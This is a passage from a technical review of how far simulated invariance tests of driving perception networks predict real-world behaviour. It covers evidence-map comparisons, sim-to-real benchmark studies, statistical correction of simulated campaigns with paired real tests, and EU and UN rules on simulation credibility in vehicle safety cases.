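On 60 new frames, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The first copy's maps placed 3.5 times as much evidence on the patch as expected by chance, while the second's placed 0.7 times as much. The first copy's evidence distance from the original network was also 2.1 times the second's. The method can therefore detect a wrong reason that isn't visible in the outputs.

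This is the best evidence for the method, but it is an easy case, because the first copy relied almost entirely on the patch. The comparison is also between different networks on the same image, whereas a simulation study compares one network on two images. In an earlier trial, the researchers planted misleading cues in synthetic images and saw no significant response, which they attribute to the simplified explanation method they used.

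Other checks gave mixed results. Repeating the search from slightly different starting points produced similar maps. A standard gradient-based method gave evidence distances similar to the search's for drivable area but almost unrelated ones for steering and lane lines (last row of the table). With the gradient method, the correlation between output agreement and evidence distance was still weak, though it reached −0.29 for lane lines. When the researchers scrambled all the steering network's learned weights, its map still correlated at 0.56 with the original, so part of the map reflects the image rather than what the network learned.

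None of the three networks passed both of the most important checks, which were a planted test and agreement between the two explanation methods. The steering network passed only the planted test, which used a patch. The drivable-area network failed a similar test but passed the agreement check, and the lane-line network passed neither.

The held-out drives are no substitute for a new dataset either, because they also come from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. Nobody has tested whether the flagged cases fail more often on real roads. Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend using a mismatch as grounds to block simulation evidence or send it for inspection, but not using a match to certify it.

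### Using the measure to improve a generator

If evidence distance measures something useful, reducing it should make synthetic images better for testing. The 2025 study reported that adjusting settings such as contrast and blur reduced evidence distance for all three networks on held-out pairs.

The November study retrained the generators themselves, one as a baseline and nine with extra training goals based on outputs, evidence maps or concepts. None of the nine had a significantly smaller evidence distance than the baseline for any network, and the three tuned for steering produced visibly broken images. The 96 pairs may have been too few to detect a small benefit, and the study differed from the earlier one in its training method and its test. For now, evidence distance is better supported as a way to find suspicious images than as a way to repair them.

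### The right output for the wrong reason in an invariance test

Suppose a network passes an invariance test by detecting a pedestrian in both a grey coat and a checked one. The detection depends on the pedestrian's own pixels when the coat is grey, but on the white stripes of the crossing when it is checked. The network may then miss the person in the checked coat on an unmarked road.

A tester can look for this without any real recording by comparing the evidence maps of the two simulated images. *Quantifying Fidelity* recommends this kind of check when a simulation changes the scene on purpose, because there is no real frame to compare with the altered image. Each map takes about a second to compute, so the maps for the twelve images in the crossing test would take about twelve seconds.

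Comparing real and simulated maps instead tests whether the network uses the same evidence in both. As with outputs, the tester has to make this comparison in the altered condition too. A match doesn't mean that the evidence is appropriate. If the network relies on the stripes in both images, the maps agree and the result may well transfer, but the network still has a dangerous weakness.

The published settings would need changes for a clothing test. With a 60-degree field of view, each of the 16 grid columns is 1.8 m wide at a distance of 25 m. A whole pedestrian fits inside one column, so the map cannot show whether the evidence moved from the outline to the coat. A finer grid around the pedestrian would help, as would replacing the average over the whole image with the detector's confidence in that one person. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with these changes.

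The tester also has to decide how much the evidence may move. Changing a pedestrian's coat creates new edges, so some of the evidence on the pedestrian will move even in a sound network. In fog, evidence should shift from distant objects to nearer ones. The tester can set a limit by measuring how much the maps differ between real recordings that vary only in ways known to be harmless, such as consecutive frames.

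The most practical use may be choosing which simulated passes to check on a test track. A tester with 1,000 passes and money for 20 real tests could start with the passes in which the evidence moved furthest. Comparing the failures found this way with those from 20 randomly chosen passes would also provide the missing evidence on whether a mismatch predicts real failures.

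## Experiments that compared simulated and real results

Nobody has yet compared a network's invariance in simulation with its invariance on real sensor data, but many researchers have tested networks on both kinds of data. The largest studies examined whether networks rank in the same order on simulated data as on real data. That is not enough for an invariance test, because its result depends on how much performance a network loses and in which scenes. There is much less evidence on whether simulation predicts either of these correctly.

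### Ranking networks in bad weather

The easiest way to simulate bad weather is to apply a filter to a photograph. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether the networks that perform best on filtered images also perform best in real bad weather. They ran segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes, on Cityscapes images altered by 15 standard filters at medium strength. They also ran the networks on ACDC, which has images of similar streets at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

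Each network's score was the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over all classes. The table gives the correlation r between scores on filtered and real images across networks. The last column is 1 − √(1 − r²), the fraction by which knowing a network's score on filtered images narrows the spread of its likely score on real images.

| Filter | Real condition | Correlation | Spread narrowed by |
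|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 | 35% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 | 50% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 | 27% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 | 6% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 | 4% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that filters reliably stand in for real conditions on average. That seems too strong for anyone testing a particular condition. The fog filter was almost useless for predicting performance in real fog, and the frost filter, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost on the image, did much better. So a filter's name doesn't reliably indicate what it predicts. The weak result for night is less surprising, since the standard brightness filter makes pictures lighter.

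*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, covers 76 segmentation networks and again concludes that filters can stand in for real conditions. It tests 61 object detectors only on filtered images, so it doesn't show whether the detector that does best in filtered fog also does best in real fog.

### Why another large study found almost no transfer

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 networks built to classify photographs in the ImageNet dataset. One of their real tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs meant to reproduce the original test set. Every ordinary network was less accurate on the new photographs, and its accuracy on the original set predicted its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

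This creates a trap. If good networks are good at everything, then almost any test will seem to predict real performance. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the part that ordinary accuracy already explains. If a network scores acc₁ on the standard test and acc₂ on the changed one, its effective robustness is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where β(acc₁) is the score on the changed test that an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy would get. Among networks trained on extra data or with special methods for robustness, effective robustness to filters had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

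An invented example shows how both studies can be right:

| Network | Clear | Simulated fog | Real fog | Simulated loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The scores in simulated and real fog have a correlation of 0.93, but the losses have a correlation of exactly zero. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated scores without removing the effect of clear-weather performance, so some of their 0.76 correlation may be due to better networks scoring higher everywhere. An invariance test measures the loss, so the measure Taori and colleagues used is more relevant.

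The studies also compared different things. Agnihotri and colleagues compared a snow filter with real snow, whereas Taori and colleagues compared the average over a large set of filters with new photographs that had no particular weather in common. There is little reason to expect tolerance of noise and blur to help with those photographs. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that specific filters might still predict specific real changes, and some, such as Gaussian blur, did noticeably better than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some sets of filters predict robustness to natural changes much better than others. It also cites earlier work in which robustness to synthetic blur strongly predicted robustness to real blur.

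The 2020 study comes closest to testing invariance in its experiment on real video. Neighbouring frames look alike to people, so a network should give the same answer for all of them, and the test scores each network on its worst frame in a short window. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes designed to fool them) did better on this test than expected from their ordinary accuracy, by 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points on two sets of videos. But among networks of one common design, this training made answers steadier and also more often wrong, lowering accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average.

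### From a ranking to a violation rate

A large loss can occur even when the correlation is perfect, as the earlier example of three networks in fog showed. Likewise, violation rates of 1%, 2% and 3% in simulation could be 10%, 20% and 30% on the road. So even a perfect ranking doesn't give an upper limit on how often a particular network will violate its tolerance on the road.

Average scores cause a further problem, even when they come from real data. Let m be the share of pedestrians that a network detects in clear weather and m′ the share of the same pedestrians that it detects in light fog. Let v be the share whose result changes in either direction. Then

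|m − m′| ≤ v ≤ min(m + m′, 2 − m − m′).

If the network detects 80% of the pedestrians in both conditions, v can be anything from 0 to 40%. At 40%, out of every 100 pedestrians, the network misses 20 in fog that it detected in clear weather and detects 20 that it missed in clear weather. The average score is the same in both conditions, so the 20 new misses show up only when the results are compared pedestrian by pedestrian.

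Averaging over classes hides even more detail. The usual Cityscapes score is an average over 19 classes, one of which is pedestrians. If a network's overlap score for pedestrians fell from 0.80 to zero and nothing else changed, its overall score would fall by only 0.04. Networks can differ by that much for unrelated reasons, so a correlation between overall scores is very weak evidence about how well they segment pedestrians.

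### Matching individual scenes

Testing whether the same scenes cause errors in simulation and in reality requires pairs of matching synthetic and real images. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, create these pairs with a network that generates a street image from a label map. They run segmentation networks on both images in each pair, then compare the results by correlating the overlap scores and by using a learned discriminator. Once they know how well results transfer, they use controlled simulations to test further scenes.

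Correlating scores image by image shows whether the same scenes are hard in both versions, which a correlation across networks cannot show. It does not measure the gap between real and synthetic scores, because the correlation would be perfect even if every real image scored 0.2 lower than its synthetic copy. Like the label-map translator described earlier, the method is also unsuitable for testing clothing.

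*3DB* checked its simulated results by rebuilding rendered scenes with real objects. This is slower than recreating real scenes in simulation, but it suits invariance tests better because the tester chooses the change first and then reproduces it in front of a real camera. It also shows whether the real and simulated results agree for each scene, instead of giving a correlation. The method is hard to scale, since a mug on a table is much easier to rebuild than a wet motorway at dusk.

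### A small car and its simulated twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a whole vehicle, a one-sixteenth-scale model car on an 11 m indoor track, with a simulated copy of the car, camera and track. Three designs of lane-keeping network drove both versions. In normal conditions, every network completed 50 laps without leaving the track, in simulation and in reality.

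They then altered the camera images during driving, using 19 filters at five strengths. With three networks, this made 285 settings, and they ran one lap in simulation and one on the real track for each. The table gives totals across the three networks.

| Type of filter | Settings | Simulated laps without failure | Real laps without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
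| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Contrast, brightness and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The simulation was too easy for blur and far too easy for changes in contrast, brightness and saturation, where it more than doubled the number of successful laps. It was slightly too hard for weather and reduced resolution. The gap appeared only when the tested factor changed, so the fifty perfect laps in both environments under normal conditions did not reveal it.

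Stocco and colleagues also scored each lap by how badly and how early the car left the track. The score was the same in both environments for 165 settings (58%), worse on the real car for 76 (27%) and worse in simulation for 44 (15%).

For a safety case, the important figure is how often a simulated success hides a real failure. Stocco and colleagues list 86 simulated successes separately (their tables differ slightly on the total), and the real car failed in 25 of them, or 29%. The rate depended heavily on the network:

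- DAVE-2 failed in 16 of 37 cases.
- Chauffeur failed in 8 of 30.
- Epoch failed in 1 of 19.

A figure for how far to trust this simulator would therefore be misleading without the name of the network.

The combined tables also show that roughly 91% of simulated failures recurred on the real car. But the real car failed in 72% of all settings, so failure was easy to predict. A simulated failure raised the chance of a real one from 72% to 91%, while a simulated success lowered it to 29%. The successes were therefore more informative, though still far too unreliable to depend on. The 91% figure alone does not show that simulated failures are trustworthy and simulated successes are not, which was the pattern in the experiment with a small wheeled robot described earlier. The percentages would also be very different in a test where real failures are rare.

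One measurement from the simulator helped identify which simulated successes might fail on the real car. The researchers ran each network repeatedly on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and recorded how much the steering varied. Half of the 42 simulated successes with above-median variation failed on the real car, compared with 4 of the other 44. The threshold came from the same simulated runs, and most of the failures came from one network, so the method needs a new test before anyone uses it to skip real-car tests.

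Adversarial patterns showed the reverse of the overall trend. The result was worse in simulation in 16 of the 36 settings, and never worse on the real car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise and variation in real images disrupt the carefully designed pattern. Anyone who uses adversarial attacks to test a network in simulation can therefore expect false alarms.

The researchers trained a separate copy of each network for each environment, one on simulated images and one on real images, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the copies, not from the simulator. The filters were digital in both environments, so the study shows whether the effect of a given filter carries over to a real car, but not whether the fog filter resembles real fog. The researchers ran only one lap per setting in each environment, so some of the mismatches may be due to chance.

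### Replacing simulated parts with real ones

A later study from some of the same researchers helps to explain where such mismatches come from. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a similar model car in four ways:

- **Software only:** the car, its sensors and the track are all simulated.
- **Vehicle in the loop:** a real car moves around a real room, but its driving software receives simulated sensor data.
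- **Mixed reality:** a real car uses its real sensors, and the computer adds simulated obstacles to the data.
- **Real:** nothing is simulated.

They tested two driving systems. One was a camera network trained on real images from the first room, and the other used lidar and conventional software to find obstacles. The three courses were an easy one, a hard one with obstacles on or just after bends, and one in a new room with a different floor and lane markings. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road.

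| System and course | Real | Software only | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

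The same simulator wrongly predicted that the camera network would fail on the hard course and succeed in the new room, so it was neither consistently strict nor consistently lenient. The new room is also the closest these experiments come to an invariance test, since a lane-keeping network should tolerate a different floor and background. The network did so in simulation but failed every time in reality. However, the shape of the track also changed, so the room's appearance may not fully explain the failures.

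The researchers could diagnose the lidar system's failures more precisely. On the hard course, they bypassed perception and gave the planning software the obstacles' exact positions. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones, and the difference between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. This is strong evidence that the four real failures came from perception, and that they didn't appear in simulation because the simulated lidar data was too clean.

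The samples are small. If the real and simulated lidar systems were equally likely to fail, all four failures would occur in the real runs about one time in 26. With 4 failures in 8 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 16% to 84%, so the exact match between mixed reality and reality is partly luck.

Mixed reality did best overall, and its images were also much closer to real ones. Their structural similarity was 0.93 in the obstacle tests, against 0.21 for fully simulated images. This comparison favors mixed reality because everything in its images except the obstacle comes from a real photograph. The simulated obstacle was not always in the right place. The overlap between virtual and real obstacles was 0.90 for a single obstacle 120 cm away, but only 0.29 for two obstacles at 160 cm.

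How useful mixed reality is for testing invariance depends on which part of the scene changes. It should work well for testing whether a real floor or background affects the detection of an obstacle. In a clothing test, the pedestrian is simulated, so the result still depends on how accurately the simulator renders a reflective jacket. In a lighting test, dimming the room's lamps darkens only the real part of the image, and the virtual pedestrian stays as bright as before unless someone adjusts the simulation to match.

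### When two simulators disagree

Real tests are expensive, so a second simulator is an attractive substitute. Stocco and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Borg and colleagues, who compared test results from two simulators and found low agreement. This shows that at least one simulator was often wrong, but without a physical test, the study could not establish which was closer to reality.

In his master's thesis, *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, Buitenweg (2025) trained driving networks in CARLA and then tested them in Gym-Duckietown, a much simpler simulator built to resemble the miniature roads on which a small real robot drives. Performance in the simple simulator correlated strongly with performance on the robot. A simple simulator that resembles the real test environment may therefore be a better predictor than a more realistic simulator of a different environment. As with Agnihotri and colleagues'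 results, though, this is a correlation across networks, so it helps with choosing a network but doesn't put an upper limit on how often the chosen one will fail.

Stocco and colleagues suggest using several simulators with different weaknesses. How much this helps depends on whether the simulators make the same mistakes. Their simulator missed about 12% of the real failures. If a second simulator also missed 12%, but independently of the first, the two together would miss only about 1.5%. If both missed the same failures, for instance because neither models sensor noise properly, they would still miss 12%. Simulators often share a game engine, a library of materials or a simplified lidar, so independence is a risky assumption. The review of 235 studies by Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise finds that the reported benefits of combining simulators do not show that results on which simulators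 agree will also match physical tests.

### How rarely researchers compare verdicts

That review also shows that the comparisons above are unusual. It sorts measurements into four types: how well simulated sensor data match real data, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 of the 235 studies report more than one type, and only three report all four. A study that measures only sensor data can show that simulated images have improved, but not that the improvement would have changed any test result.

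Only eight studies report how often a system passed or failed, or how often a human had to take over. In 89 studies, the researchers tested the simulator or test equipment rather than a driving function. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail and separate routine scenes from those close to the pass mark. Readers of *Mind the Gap!* have to work out those combinations from several tables.

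The review doesn't count tests that change one irrelevant factor, because it has no category for them, but they appear to be very rare. None of the driving experiments above changed a single physical factor, such as a coat or a street lamp, in both a simulator and the real world and then compared the same network's outputs. The nearest examples, which are from outside driving, tested robot arms on new table patterns in SIMPLER and in reality, and a single-photon camera on partly hidden objects in simulation and in reality.

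## Using a few real tests to correct many simulated ones

Experiments that change one physical factor in both a simulator and the real world are slow and expensive, which is probably why they are rare. But a tester with a few hundred of these comparisons can use them to correct the results of a simulated campaign a hundred times larger. Statisticians call this technique a control variate or, when a predictive model produces the larger set of results, prediction-powered inference. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, note that survey statisticians have had an equivalent method since the 1970s.

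### The estimator

Suppose a tester wants to know how often changing a pedestrian's coat makes a network violate its tolerance on real data. The tester runs N scenes in simulation only, and n other scenes both in simulation and for real. If S is the simulated result for a scene and R the real one, the estimate is

λ · (mean of S over the N simulated scenes) + (mean of R − λS over the n pairs).

The number λ sets how much weight the simulator gets. *PPI++* (2023) explains that with λ = 0, the estimate is the ordinary average of the real tests. With λ = 1, it is the simulated average plus the average difference, real minus simulated, in the pairs.

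Suppose the network violates its tolerance in 3% of 20,000 simulated scenes. In 200 paired scenes, it does so in 6% of the real versions and 2% of the simulated ones. With λ = 1, the estimated real violation rate is 3% + (6% − 2%) = 7%. This is higher than the 6% from the real tests alone because the paired scenes seem to have been slightly easier than average, with 2% simulated violations instead of 3%.

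The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is badly wrong. Its expected value is

λ·E[S] + E[R] − λ·E[S] = E[R],

so any error in the simulator cancels. This has two conditions. The paired scenes and the simulated scenes must be random draws from the same population, and the tester must not choose λ by looking at the pairs used for the correction. "Unbiased" also means only that the estimate is right on average over many repetitions. A poor simulator can still make a single estimate less precise.

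### What 200 real tests are worth

Let σ² be the variance of the real results and ρ the correlation between R and S across the pairs. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is approximately

σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N].

Real tests alone would give σ²/n. Comparing the two shows how many real tests the combined data are worth. For n = 200:

| Correlation ρ | Worth with N = 20,000 | Worth with unlimited simulation |
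|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 220 | 220 |
| 0.70 | 390 | 390 |
| 0.95 | 1,900 | 2,050 |

More simulation cannot shrink the first term of the formula, so at ρ = 0.7 a tester gains almost nothing by simulating more than 20,000 scenes. A better simulator or more real tests would help much more.

The tester has to estimate λ from data, and a poor estimate can make the result worse than using real tests alone. Mani and colleagues show that when results are normally distributed and simulated tests are plentiful, ρ must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the method to help. This threshold is 0.24 for n = 20 pairs and 0.07 for n = 200.

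Using the same pairs to choose λ and to calculate the correction also tends to bias the estimate slightly and make its margin of error too small. Cross-fitting removes the bias. The tester splits the pairs in half, chooses λ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Cross-fitting raises the minimum correlation to 0.35 with 20 pairs and 0.10 with 200.

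### Savings measured so far

Two projects tested the idea on real machines. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it for a self-driving car and a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied its version, SureSim, to a robot arm picking up objects.

| Task | Pairs | Correlation | Real tests saved |
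|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Val: distance to nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Sim2Val: speed error of a four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | Under 1% |
| SureSim: first network | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| SureSim: second network, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| SureSim: second network, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

The driving result is impressive because 138 real tests, combined with simulated ones, were as informative as 807 real tests. But the correlation of 0.995 is weak evidence that the simulator could predict how a new coat affects detection. The simulator reconstructed each scene from the real recording, and the distance to the nearest vehicle probably depends mostly on how busy the intersection is.

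For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues raised the weak correlation to 0.62 by training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. But training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

At a correlation of 0.72, the formula predicts that SureSim should save nearly half of the real tests, but it saves only a quarter. It probably saves less because it fixes λ at 1 and provides a stronger guarantee, with margins of error that are valid for any number of trials. Badithela and colleagues warn that Sim2Val's margins can be too small when there are few pairs.

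The last two rows of the table use the same robot, network and simulator. The fourth starting position was harder than the others in simulation and in reality, and most of the correlation came from that difference. Without that position, the simulator could not predict which attempts would fail. The same could easily happen with weather. If a tester pools clear and foggy scenes, ρ may be high merely because fog is harder in both simulation and reality, even if the simulator cannot predict which foggy scenes cause violations.

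SureSim also shows how hard it is to draw all the test cases from one population. The real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated objects came from an online library. The researchers removed library objects with no real counterpart, but the guarantee still depends on how well the two collections match. Tests of a driving system have the same problem if the paired scenes come from real routes and the simulation-only scenes come from a random generator.

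More recently, researchers have mostly tried to get more out of the available data. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same estimator for robot arms, with Gaussian splatting as the simulator. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) remove the need for exact pairs. They train a model to predict the real result from a description of the scene, using results from simulators, other regions or earlier software, and then correct its predictions with real tests of the current system. In a driving experiment that used a detailed simulation in place of reality, the method cut the variance by up to 38.4%. It also consistently reduced the variance in a block-stacking experiment with a real robot arm.

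Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) object in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that corrections like these work well only when the simulator is close to reality. Their alternative gives a real test more weight when simulators predict with high confidence whether its result will be above or below the running average. Unequal weights can bias the estimate, so the method beats ordinary testing only when the gain in precision outweighs the bias. This possible bias makes the method harder to defend in a safety argument than an unbiased estimator.

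### Correcting an invariance test

Each real result in an invariance test compares two recordings, so a complete unit has four parts: the real scene with a grey coat, the same scene with a checked coat, and a simulated copy of each. R is the change in output between the two real recordings, or just 1 for a violation and 0 for a pass. S is the same measure for the simulated pair.

The relevant correlation is then between the real change and the simulated change. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive this for matched pairs in general and point out that the correlation between changes can be much higher or lower than the correlation between absolute results. For example, a simulator may predict very well which pedestrians are hard to detect because they are distant or half hidden, but be unable to predict which ones go undetected when they change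 coats.

The closest thing to a measured correlation between simulated and real failures comes from the model-car experiment by Stocco and colleagues, in which a failed lap under an image filter is effectively a violation of invariance. Their counts imply a correlation of about 0.63, which would make each real lap, when combined with many simulated ones, worth about 1.7 real laps used alone. This is probably optimistic for any single filter, because the data mix mild filters with severe ones.

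Rare violations make the method less useful. Chen and colleagues also show how to calculate ρ for yes-or-no results. Suppose a simulator catches 80% of real violations and wrongly reports a violation in 5% of the scenes that pass in reality:

| Real violation rate | Simulator is right | Correlation | 200 real tests are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% of the time | 0.76 | 465 |
| 2% | 95% of the time | 0.43 | 244 |

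The simulator is right more often in the second case but helps much less, because most of the violations it reports are false alarms.

A simulator can rank networks well even if its errors for different networks are not correlated enough to be useful. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested 45 control networks on each of two simulated running and walking tasks, using a physics simulator in place of reality and a learned model in place of the simulator. The learned model ranked the networks well (rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80). But when two networks started from the same position, the model's errors for them were almost unrelated (correlations of 0.01 and 0.09), so matching the starting positions had almost no benefit. This is probably because the networks soon moved differently and met different situations.

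Invariance tests of perception can avoid this problem. If the network only processes recorded images and does not steer, the viewpoint stays the same whatever it detects.

### Ways to build a real matched pair

| Method | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated drives over one route | Weather, season, height of the sun | Traffic, parked cars and camera position change too |
| Fog or rain chamber | Fog, rain | Short distances and artificial droplets |
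| Controllable lamps | Street lighting | Needs darkness |
| Swapped clothing or panels | Colour, pattern, material | Clothes also differ in folds and outline |
| Filters on the lens | Brightness, haze, dirt | The filter affects near and far objects equally |

Repeated drives produce a lot of data cheaply, but the tester has to match frames by position and leave out anything that moved. They work best for signs, lane markings and kerbs. To test the effect of the sun's height, the tester can record the same street all day from a parked car, which at least keeps the camera still.

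Fog chambers make it easy to record a scene in clear air and then again in fog without moving anything. The earlier doubts about whether chamber fog resembles natural fog also apply to these pairs.

Lamps and clothing offer the cleanest comparisons, but driving tests take a lot of work. Kidd and Spivey needed 167 runs to test three cars in 26 conditions each, even though they stopped early whenever a car clearly did or did not respond. Two hundred matched pairs would take at least 400 runs, about seven times as many as they ran per car.

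A perception test can be much cheaper because the car does not have to move. The crew parks it 25 m from a mannequin, records a few seconds, changes the mannequin's coat and records again. These recordings lack motion blur, so some pairs should still come from a moving car. For lidar, panels with known infrared reflectance would test the material effects that most simulators lack.

Putting a grey filter on the lens simulates low light better than darkening a finished image does, because less light reaches the sensor and the noise is therefore real. A diffusing filter can similarly put real halos around lamps, but neither filter can imitate fog.

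For each real recording, the tester also has to build a simulated copy, which means measuring the positions of objects, the light level and, ideally, the reflectance of the clothing. Badithela and colleagues made such copies less sensitive to small measurement errors by running each simulated trial from 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square and averaging the results. Someone testing a driving system could do the same with slightly shifted cameras.

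Some pairs should be repeat recordings with nothing changed. If the network's output moves beyond the tolerance in 3% of scenes when the crew records the same coat twice, a 4% violation rate with a different coat is mostly noise.

### Where the correction breaks down

**The paired tests may miss rare violations.** If 1% of real scenes cause a violation, there is a 13% chance that 200 pairs will include none. Suppose the simulated copies of those 200 scenes also show none, and the full simulated campaign has a violation rate of 0.1%. The correction is then zero, and the usual formula gives an estimate of 0.1% with a tiny margin of error. But 200 real tests without a violation can only rule out rates above about 1.5%. The tester should report that limit or use a method, like SureSim's, whose margins hold for small samples.

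The estimate is also an average, so a network could have a low violation rate and still miss everyone in a reflective jacket. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only average performance and that safety also requires attention to the worst cases.

**Pairs from clear weather provide no information about fog.** In the earlier fog example, the simulated confidence was 0.78 and the real value was 0.55. A tester with only clear-weather pairs would add 0.10 to the simulated value and get 0.88, increasing the error from 0.23 to 0.33. Each condition needs its own pairs, and preferably its own λ.

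Pairs that the tester picks because they look suspicious, for example because the decisive evidence moved, are good for finding faults but are not a random sample. The tester can still use them to correct the simulated results if the chance of choosing each scene is known. A scene that was ten times as likely to be chosen then counts a tenth as much.

**A software or sensor change can alter both the gap and the correlation.** Lambertenghi and colleagues note that software changes can require new evidence. An old λ still gives an unbiased estimate, as any fixed value does, but the estimate may be less precise. An old correction can bias the estimate because the gap depends on the network.

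With recorded pairs, a software update takes fairly little work, because the tester can run the new network on the stored images and redo the calculations. A new camera or lidar usually means recording the scenes again. New scenes are also needed if developers keep adjusting the network until it does well on the same 200, because its performance on those no longer represents its performance elsewhere on the road.

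## When a simulated pass can count as evidence in a safety case

Before a driverless vehicle goes on sale, its manufacturer normally has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulators accept simulated results as part of that evidence if certain conditions are met. Most of these conditions concern the simulator as a whole, so a manufacturer could meet them and still not know whether a network whose output is unaffected by a coat in simulation will also be unaffected by a real coat.

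### European law

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Under Part 3 of its Annex III, approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and the authority has to run or witness a list of physical tests. One of these has a pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 km/h, but the listed tests do not vary the pedestrian's clothing. The manufacturer has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays under safe control in untested conditions that can occur within the operational design domain. In a safety case, simulated invariance tests would mostly serve as evidence for this claim.

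Part 4 of the same annex sets out principles for judging whether a simulation is credible. Several bear directly on invariance tests:

- The manufacturer must provide "justification that the tolerance for sim-real correlation is acceptable for the test objective".
- The scenarios used to validate the simulation must cover the operational design domain as far as possible. The detection rate is one of the suggested measures.
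- Models with random elements must have a known variance, and it must be possible to repeat a run exactly.
- The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty in the simulation's inputs, parameters and structure, work out its effect on the results and add safety margins to match.
- The manufacturer must store every version of the simulation that produced data for certification.

In an invariance test, the safety margin reduces the loss allowed in simulation. Suppose the share of pedestrians a network detects may fall by at most 10 percentage points in fog. Paired tests show that it falls 2 points more in real fog than in simulated fog, with an upper limit of 5 points on that difference. The network then passes only if the share falls by no more than 5 points in simulation (10 minus 5).

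Part 4 has two gaps, however. It requires a tolerance for "correlation" without defining the word. If the authority accepts a statistical correlation, a simulator could score perfectly while badly understating the effect of fog. Part 4 also lets the manufacturer choose whether to validate individual models (such as the camera and lidar models), the sensors together with their surroundings, or the integrated system. Validating only the integrated system can hide errors that offset each other, as some did in Waabi's paired highway drives.

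*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the law in March 2026, mainly to add rules for automated parking, and left Part 4 unchanged. A separate United Nations regulation on driver assistance systems, which leave a human driver responsible, has its own annex of credibility principles.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, UN committees voted for two sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a different agreement, including the United States. Both require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

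Neither set of rules yet binds manufacturers on its own. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth object, it will enter into force around 30 January 2027. The global regulation takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, but can decline by giving written reasons.

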